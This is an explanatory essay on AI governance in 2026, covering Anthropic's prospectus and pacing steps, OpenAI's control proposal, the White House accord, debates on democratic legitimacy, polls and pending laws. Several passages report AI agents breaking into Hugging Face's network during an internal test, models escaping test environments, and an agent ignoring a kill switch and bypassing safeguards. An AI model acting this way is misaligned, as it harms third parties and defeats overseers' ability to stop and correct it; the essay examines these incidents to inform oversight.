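Companies can face lawsuits over false or missing statements in a prospectus, so they have a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic made public its draft prospectus, which has about 94 pages on risk. It wrote that advanced systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and ...", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. It also warned that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for it to obtain insurance, which is the problem Shavell described.

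The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every danger their lawyers can think of, so a long list of risks is weaker evidence of what the managers believe than the business plan is. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also takes the document to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry.

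Anthropic's computing contracts are another obstacle to slowing down. Reuters saw an earlier, confidential draft of the company's IPO filing, which showed planned spending of at least $518 billion over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). About 80% of that, roughly $414 billion, was either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The total was redacted in the public version in October. MarketWatch added up the individual deals and got $807 billion, but that includes spending Anthropic may never be obliged to make. Tully's later total falls between the $518 billion and $807 billion figures.

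Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $4.3 billion every six weeks, once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Delaying a training run doesn't waste that money, because Anthropic can use the same chips to serve paying customers. But the fixed bills make it much harder for Anthropic to afford withholding a finished model from those customers.

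### The statements of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers must slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. The essay outlines legislation that would apply to every frontier developer, and it announces several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* and Tech Trenches give the details:

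- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.
- It postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while testing continued.
- After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to develop more capable ones. Work on safety and security is exempt.

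Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The October prospectus had already mentioned a postponement of "more than a month", so the delay was not news in November. The earlier mention makes the announcement less convincing as a new sacrifice, but it makes the delay itself more believable, because Anthropic could be sued over what the prospectus said. Meanwhile, Anthropic continued to release products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading.

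The share price is a poor guide to the cost. It rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Anthropic was also joining a set of global stock indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote.

The 14-day rule is the most interesting of the three steps because it applies directly to AI's role in building its own successors, but it slows research very little. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model would make their work 10% faster, two weeks without it would set them back little more than a day. The rule would slow them substantially only if each model were a very large improvement on the last, and then two weeks might be too short to examine the new model properly.

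Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks all of this falls far short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, more than America's lead over China allows, so companies and governments should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If the numbers in Gan's model are right, a slowdown on that scale is needed, since the model's safe pace adds more than four years. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will pull rivals into a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that being a leading company also draws rivals into the race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

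A few hours after Amodei's statement appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, could slip out of human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each agreed capability threshold. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

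OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to define a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models process text in fragments, and each developer divides words differently. Suppose two laboratories' models both give a certain word a one-in-16 chance. A laboratory that treats the word as one fragment would record a perplexity of 16. A laboratory that splits it into two fragments, each with a one-in-four chance, would record 4 for an equally good prediction.

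Developers could fix that problem by agreeing to measure per character. A more serious problem, which Pachocki also acknowledges, is that perplexity does not measure the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do when given an hour to reason. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, a significant concession given their commercial value, but the scores come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

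OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor a model. Researchers now often do this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Brockman warned that this may stop working as models do more of their computation without writing it down. That concern is specific and testable, but the larger proposal is still vague. OpenAI gave no number for the limit and left open who would enforce it and what part governments would play.

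In both statements, the companies ask for rules that also bind their competitors. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Two of the companies with the most to gain from governing themselves were therefore arguing that no company can do so adequately while its rivals are unconstrained.

### The White House accord

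The nearest thing to a common standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
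2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes what doesn't.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with any problems.

The demand about hacking plainly responds to the summer's incidents, but the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm analysis, treats it as a light approach chosen while calls for regulation were growing. The signatories did allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

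The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on two deadlines, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will put their controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has set the standards it will be audited against.

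Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company will choose its own auditor, and two clean reports may not mean the same thing. The value of an audit will also depend heavily on how thoroughly the auditor searches. Suppose the first three break-ins Anthropic discovered took place in one test run each, out of 141,000. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Even with thirty such runs, the chance would be only about 19%. A useful audit has to search the complete records with automated tools, so the auditor needs nearly the same access as the company's own staff.

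Anthropic had started to give outsiders such access before the deadline, for METR's assessment that autumn, but it heavily redacted the published version. Amodei had conceded the basic difficulty in September, when he wrote of Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

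Almost everything known about the companies' conduct in 2026 comes from such reports. They are enough to establish that the break-ins happened, because a company gains little by inventing them, and that developers will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. But there is no way to tell from them how many incidents went unreported, or how often a company considered a warning and carried on. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so the board may learn this without the public finding out.

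## Who has the right to decide whether such systems are built?

People would learn more from published audits about how AI companies use their power, but the audits would not establish that the companies have a right to it. Suppose a company builds transformative AI next year, and nobody is hurt, diseases disappear and incomes double. Some political philosophers would still object that the decision was not the company's to make, much as a homeowner might object if a neighbour rebuilt their house without permission, even if the new house was better.

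This objection is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision regardless of how well it turns out. A company cannot answer it by doing more safety work.

### Asking before building

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal think democracies should decide whether they want AGI at all before discussing how to make it safe. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, an essay from early 2024, argue roughly as follows:

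1. In a democracy the people are sovereign. Citizens govern together as equals, at least through their representatives.
2. AGI could change economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, so building it would profoundly affect everyone.
3. AGI is not inevitable. Societies have held back human cloning, and they could hold back AGI.
4. A choice that affects everyone so deeply belongs to the people as a whole. (The essay relies on this premise without quite stating it.)
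5. At present a few people at a few companies are making the choice, and a company's board cannot adequately represent everyone else.

They conclude that it is undemocratic for companies to pursue AGI on their own authority, and that the public should first decide explicitly that it wants AGI. Safety rules don't meet this demand because they govern how companies build AGI, on the assumption that someone will build it.

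The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Printing, the contraceptive pill and the internet changed many lives, and no electorate approved them in advance. Lazar and Pascal could reply that AGI would change far more, but then they would have to say how much change is enough to require prior approval. Cloning is also an awkward precedent, because countries stopped it with a prohibition, which is a limit rather than a system of prior approval.

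When a legislature does nothing, companies that need approval to build such systems have to stop, while companies that are free to build them until a law says otherwise can carry on. Requiring approval also means deciding when it is needed, which is hard because companies improve their models in small steps and there is no agreed definition of AGI.

Lazar and Pascal see a further danger even if AGI does exactly what people ask. A machine better than most people at every cognitive task would probably also be better at designing and enforcing rules. Schools, workplaces and government agencies would be tempted to let it do so, and eventually to let it choose their priorities. Lazar and Pascal argue that human overseers would offer little protection, because experience with automation shows that people fail to use the controls they have. If this is right, the public has a strong reason to insist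 on deciding early, since it might not be able to take back its political decisions once it relied on AGI to make them.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

Landemore and Tasioulas wrote *We need to democratize AI* days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. They think the board lost partly because it lacked legitimacy. Four directors had made a decision with consequences far outside the company and had explained it only vaguely. Landemore and Tasioulas want "deliberative accountability", which requires decision-makers to give reasons for their decisions. They consider state regulation too slow to rely on, so they propose holding AI companies accountable through citizens' assemblies.

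Organisers of such an assembly choose ordinary people by lot, so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and reach a decision. In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI*, Landemore notes that for 40 years governments have experimented with involving citizens in lawmaking, mostly locally and on a small scale. She hopes AI could help extend such deliberation to the whole world.

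Members chosen by lot have no campaign to fund, and few are likely to own much of an AI company. But voters cannot remove them if they decide badly.

The OpenAI episode also supports the proposal less than it seems to. Employees forced the board to give way by threatening to leave, and they could have made the same threat to an assembly. An assembly's decision would bind a company only if a law or the company's charter made it binding. The governments that Landemore and Tasioulas consider too slow would have to pass that law.

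### Claims to a share, claims to a say

Public ownership is another way to give the public control. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) examines the reasons for it and separates those based on justice from those based on democracy.

The arguments from justice concern who gets the money. AI models learned from text, images and records of behaviour that a huge number of people produced. Paying them individually would give most of them very little, because one person's data is worth almost nothing by itself. Furendal reports that most people who sell their data through specialised companies can earn only $5 to $15 a month. He therefore treats the data as a commons, like shared land that companies have fenced off. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that people who lost access to the earth in this way were owed compensation, and proposed a grant for everyone at the age of 21.

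Furendal considers the objection that data, unlike land, remains available after a company uses it, so a developer is more like someone who builds a hydroelectric plant on a stream and leaves the water flowing for others. He replies that companies collected the data when good human writing was uniquely cheap and plentiful, before AI-generated text spread across the internet. This reply explains why later developers are worse off, but it doesn't show that the original writers lost anything.

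His other reason based on justice is that automation could reduce welfare states' income just as more people need help, because these states depend heavily on taxing wages.

Furendal accepts that neither reason strictly requires public ownership, because taxes and a basic income could also spread the money. But he thinks shared ownership has a political advantage. People often resent taxes because they feel that something of theirs is being taken, while a dividend goes to citizens as part-owners of the companies.

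The democratic reasons are about who decides. Furendal cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing economic enterprises. On this view, a company could do exactly what the public wants and still fall short, because the public never authorised it to decide.

The last reason concerns companies' power over government. Rich companies lobby for weaker rules, and governments may not even attempt a law that would drive investment abroad. Redistributing the profits would not remove this power, and the companies could use it to undermine regulation. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling where private power threatens the institutions that protect justice and democracy. Whether private power is close to doing so is a factual question. In 2026 the US government could still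 designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk over the company's objections, which suggests that the state still had considerable power. Whether public ownership would work in practice is a separate question.

### What company consultations leave out

AI companies have tried to involve the public, but they often mean something else by democracy. When Meta spoke of "democratizing" AI, it meant giving more people access to a model (Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*), which does not change who makes the decisions.

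Some companies have gone further and asked people what they want. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for judging such exercises, the Democracy Levels, which measures how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | In the example |
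|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The public writes the rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the public's rules if that is feasible |
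| 4 | Starts automatically | A set condition triggers a binding process, whether or not the company wants one |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

Anthropic's best-known exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, arguably reaches level 1. Stilgoe reports in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* that Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans vote on statements such as "the AI should not be toxic". Anthropic then merged and slightly reworded the results to train a research model, and used one clause in training a model it released.

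Ovadya and colleagues also put Meta's Community Forums at level 1. Hélène Landemore told Democracy Technologies that she was fairly close to the people running Meta's processes but still didn't know what had become of the recommendations, and that it sounded increasingly like "a big PR push". Yet Meta has shown that a company can choose to bind itself. Its Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual social media posts, although Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

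Moving up the scale would not answer the main objection if the company still chose the question. Anthropic asked participants how a model should behave, but not whether the company should build a more capable one. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control in this way, because whoever accepts inputs also decides which questions they can address.

Erman and Furendal accept in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that companies can strengthen democratic values by being open and accountable. But companies cannot decide on the public's behalf, because nobody has given them that authority.

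Ovadya and colleagues defend starting the experiments inside companies because companies can act faster than governments and operate across borders. This is a good reason to run them, but a company that sets up a process voluntarily may be able to end it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### The liberal reply

Free-market liberals reject the starting point, arguing that people in a free society do not need a majority's permission to invent, sell or buy something. In *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, written for a taxpayers' campaign group, McGarry (2026) argues that "the people" who are supposed to give permission do not exist, because real governments act for temporary coalitions and a policy that 50.1% of voters support is rarely the will of everyone.

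Markets and voluntary associations let people choose differently. One school can ban AI tutors while the school next door uses them, but a national vote would impose one answer on both. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a "homogenizing" kind of democracy that treats the majority's values as the true ones and pressures minorities to go along. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI and argues that the case for doing so is weak.

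McGarry uses Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military use of its models to show what public control can mean in practice. The administration could have ended the contract and found another supplier, but it tried to punish the company. McGarry thinks officials did this for their own reasons and that the American people had no part in it. He values companies as a counterweight to the state, which can also abuse its power.

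This reply is strong for products that people can refuse but weaker for those they can't, because the liberal freedom to choose has never included a freedom to harm others. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for deciding democratically is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to make the process worthwhile. Training a system that might escape human control meets all three conditions, while an AI tutor in a school that parents can leave hardly qualifies.

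Job losses are an intermediate case. A translator who loses clients to a cheaper AI system cannot opt out, but liberals don't usually give workers a veto over their competitors. A liberal could therefore consistently deny that the public must approve every transformation of the economy and still hold that no company may gamble with other people's lives. For that liberal, legitimacy depends partly on safety, because a technology that was certain to harm nobody would not need the public's consent.

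National borders complicate the view that the public must approve such systems. If everyone affected by AGI has a right to a say, an American vote would leave out most of them, since only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Erman and Furendal accept the principle that those affected should decide on equal terms, but note that citizens have little influence over global institutions so distant from their lives. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes asking hundreds of millions of people through the AI companies' own chatbots. This would solve the problem of reach, but it would give those companies control of the consultation.

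The objection is stronger against approving AGI than against forbidding it, because approval exposes foreigners to a new danger without their consent. If an electorate forbids its own companies to build AGI, foreigners may lose some benefits, but the ban doesn't endanger them in a new way.

### What the public says

Elected governments may not speak even for their own citizens on this question. *Lost in Translation*, which compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted the public about AI, concludes in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening". In an October 2026 AP-NORC survey, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to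 keep AI under human control. President Trump opposed slowing AI development, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

Americans are much less sure who should be in charge. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at six or higher, and 48% chose ten. The survey then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could choose one of these answers:

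- the US government
- a foreign government
- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among respondents who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to favour a multinational partnership and less likely to favour private firms. Those who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI tended to favour the US government or private firms.

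Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion. It could equally mean that respondents distrust every institution on the list, or that they want nobody to operate such systems, and these readings have very different policy implications.

Other polls show how much depends on the choices offered. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, from December 2025, the tech industry was the most popular overseer with 28%. But state governments had 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, so 61% chose some public body. The same results could be reported as a preference for industry or as a preference for government by more than two to one. When Fathom's *AI Governance* asked people whether decisions should be shared or left to companies, they preferred sharing by 53% to 35%. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that citizens in several countries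 tend to prefer public governance to self-regulation, and international collaboration to national authority.

These results undermine any claim that Americans have silently consented to the present pace, but they do not show that Americans would refuse if asked. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that people wanted companies and government to share responsibility for managing it.

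No poll can give the approval that Lazar and Pascal want, because respondents answer within minutes, hear no evidence and know that their answers will have no effect. A citizens' assembly might answer the same question differently. A larger majority would not refute McGarry either, who denies that majorities have the right to decide.

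## Can governments regulate private development from outside?

A government can control a dangerous business without owning it. Airlines are mostly private companies, but they cannot carry passengers in an aircraft that regulators have not certified. Drug makers cannot sell a new medicine until regulators have reviewed the trials. Amodei used both industries as examples in his November essay, arguing that one company that breaks the rules can endanger the public even if most others behave well. According to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (NTV, 2026), he also thought that evaluators stationed inside AI companies could work somewhat like bank supervisors.

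The comparison is imperfect because a medicine harms few people before it goes on sale, whereas a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal OpenAI test, and at least one of the models they ran on was unreleased. A law that applied only to products on the market would not have covered that attack, so it is a good test of the rules that governments have adopted or proposed.

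### What each tool needs

Disclosure rules are the lightest form of regulation. They require developers to publish their safety plans and test results and report serious incidents, so that others can hold them to what they wrote. This works only if the law punishes false statements and defines an incident broadly enough. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum comparison of state laws with a June 2026 federal draft, notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Under these definitions, a developer might not have to report a model that broke into a company's network but did no damage.

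An independent audit checks whether the disclosures are true. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) reports that safety claims currently rest on tests by developers or by vendors they choose. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, so the federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Auditors also need the right to run their own tests, because they could spend months at a company and learn little if its staff chose what to show them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem about the access that leading companies promised outsiders in September.

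Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private auditors lack. They mainly need enough staff. Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year, and each review takes one team six weeks. A team that works 45 weeks a year can do 7.5 reviews, so the testing agency needs three teams to cover all 20 models. If each developer also has eight internal versions a year that need review, the total rises to 60 reviews and the agency needs eight teams.

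Licensing also lets an agency refuse a release, and its effect depends heavily on what happens when the agency misses a deadline. With only two teams, the agency in the example would review 15 of the 20 released models. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the other five are released without review. If it counts as refusal, those five wait, whether or not they are safe, and the queue grows every year. Under the American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

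A stop order lets an official halt a model that is already running. It works only if somebody notices the danger quickly and the developer has a reliable way to switch the model off. Switching a model off can be harder than it sounds. In one incident, an OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and bypassed several other safeguards before staff stopped it manually, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

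Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, but only if the victim can identify the developer responsible and prove that it caused the damage, and the developer can afford to pay. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but a small hospital might not have. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack. The case may show how far existing law already reaches.

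Insurance can make up for a developer's limited assets, but only if somebody is willing to sell it. American nuclear operators had a similar problem. The law requires them to buy private cover for each site and to contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident at any site exceeds that cover, and it limits their liability beyond that. AI developers could have a similar fund, but with so few contributors it would be small compared with the damage from the worst disasters, and a liability limit would bring back the problem Shavell described.

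### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think that neither governments nor companies can write good detailed rules for AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose a division of labour:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
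3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Private regulators could pay enough to attract experts and could update their methods without waiting for a legislature. They would also have a reason to invent cheaper ways of making AI safe, because developers would prefer a regulator that achieved the required outcome at lower cost. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, similarly argued in a July statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers should be accountable for real-world results.

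Competition between regulators improves safety only if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones. Suppose a careless regulator leaves its client with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one leaves 0.1%. After five years, the careless regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careful one a 99.5% chance. The government will probably see two clean records, while developers see that one regulator is faster and cheaper. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

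The government could judge regulators on more frequent events, such as escapes from test environments, or it could introduce faults deliberately and see which regulators find them. These methods would work for ordinary failures and perhaps for break-ins, but much less well for dangers that have never occurred.

Another difficulty is that a regulatory market for frontier AI would have few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. That seems right for frontier models, but a regulatory market makes more sense for the thousands of companies that build products with them.

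### The law so far

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws already in force. Since August 2025, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, summarise the content used to train it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a developer to withdraw one. But the Act largely excludes models that a company uses only internally.

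California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter. It would have let the state sue developers over serious harm and required them to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Later bills in several states put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also adopted a frontier safety law, SB 315. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the office of Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan put all three states' laws in the same category.

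| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with over 10^25 operations | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers with sales over $500 million that train models with over 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
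| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California after amendment | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state fines are tiny for these companies. At October's rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine depends on a company's sales in the previous year, so Anthropic's maximum in 2026 is about $138 million. Its sales in the first nine months of 2026 alone would raise the 2027 maximum to roughly $1 billion.

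SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so a weak framework imposes few duties. The law would let Anthropic remove another commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It does partly cover internal use, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves.

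CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The consensus may exist partly because publishing a framework requires so little of developers. Publication lets outsiders notice when a developer drops a promise, but it doesn't give officials the power to stop a dangerous model.

California may soon go further. According to Wiblin, the state enacted several more AI safety laws in autumn 2026, and Governor Newsom has since recommended much stronger ones. These would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, put every major AI company under continuing review by independent evaluators, and limit the computing power a company could use for AI research run by AI. They would also require kill switches that a company's own AI could not disable. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement. The proposals went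 to the legislature, which was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on them.

### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, three bills in Congress would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is narrower and would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

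| Bill | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Covers internal use? | Liability or penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Yes, with tests before internal deployment | Developer liable for unintended actions against third parties; civil penalties | Emergency powers almost at once, most rules after 18 months |
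| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce regulator, which must approve each release | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | Partly, through audits of recursive self-improvement | Civil or criminal penalties in the July version | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | DHS | No | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Rules due 90 days after enactment |

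*A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison leaves open.*

The Kill Switch Act responds to the Hugging Face attack but would not cover it. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. The attack began in such a test and involved an unreleased model.

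The bill's thresholds could also exempt new models in their first year, when people know least about them. The bill covers a system only if training it costs over $100 million at US cloud prices and, when a company offers the system to others, the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would not meet the earnings threshold if only earnings from that particular model count. The bill's fine of $20 million a day is only about 9% of what Anthropic earned on an average day in October.

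The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broad draft law in June. Under that draft, licensed verification organisations would audit developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). They would check compliance with the law and assess the developers' own safety plans. This is a smaller role than Hadfield and Clark proposed, because the verifiers would not write the rules. The July version of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

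The dispute over these drafts was mostly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged that preemption made it do more harm than good. A Senate draft in September combined preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

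Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add duties to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original with her, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills would now override stronger state laws. The change matters because a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could leave the public less protected than no federal law at all.

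The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system under which no advanced model could be sold without approval. The SAFE AI Act draft has no general licence, but it would give the government more control over what happens inside a company. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs, one of its Democratic sponsors, described the draft as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

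Of the four bills, the SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face case best. Under it, government staff would have tested the models before OpenAI used them internally, and Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim to compensation. But models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google escaped during tests of their hacking ability in 2026. A law that requires more of these tests will create more opportunities for escape unless it also sets security standards for them, including those the government runs.

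Other proposals would regulate companies rather than models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, still an outline, would require every AI company to hold a charter, much as national banks do, and renew it every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. But the outline does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes, so it is unclear who would need a charter.

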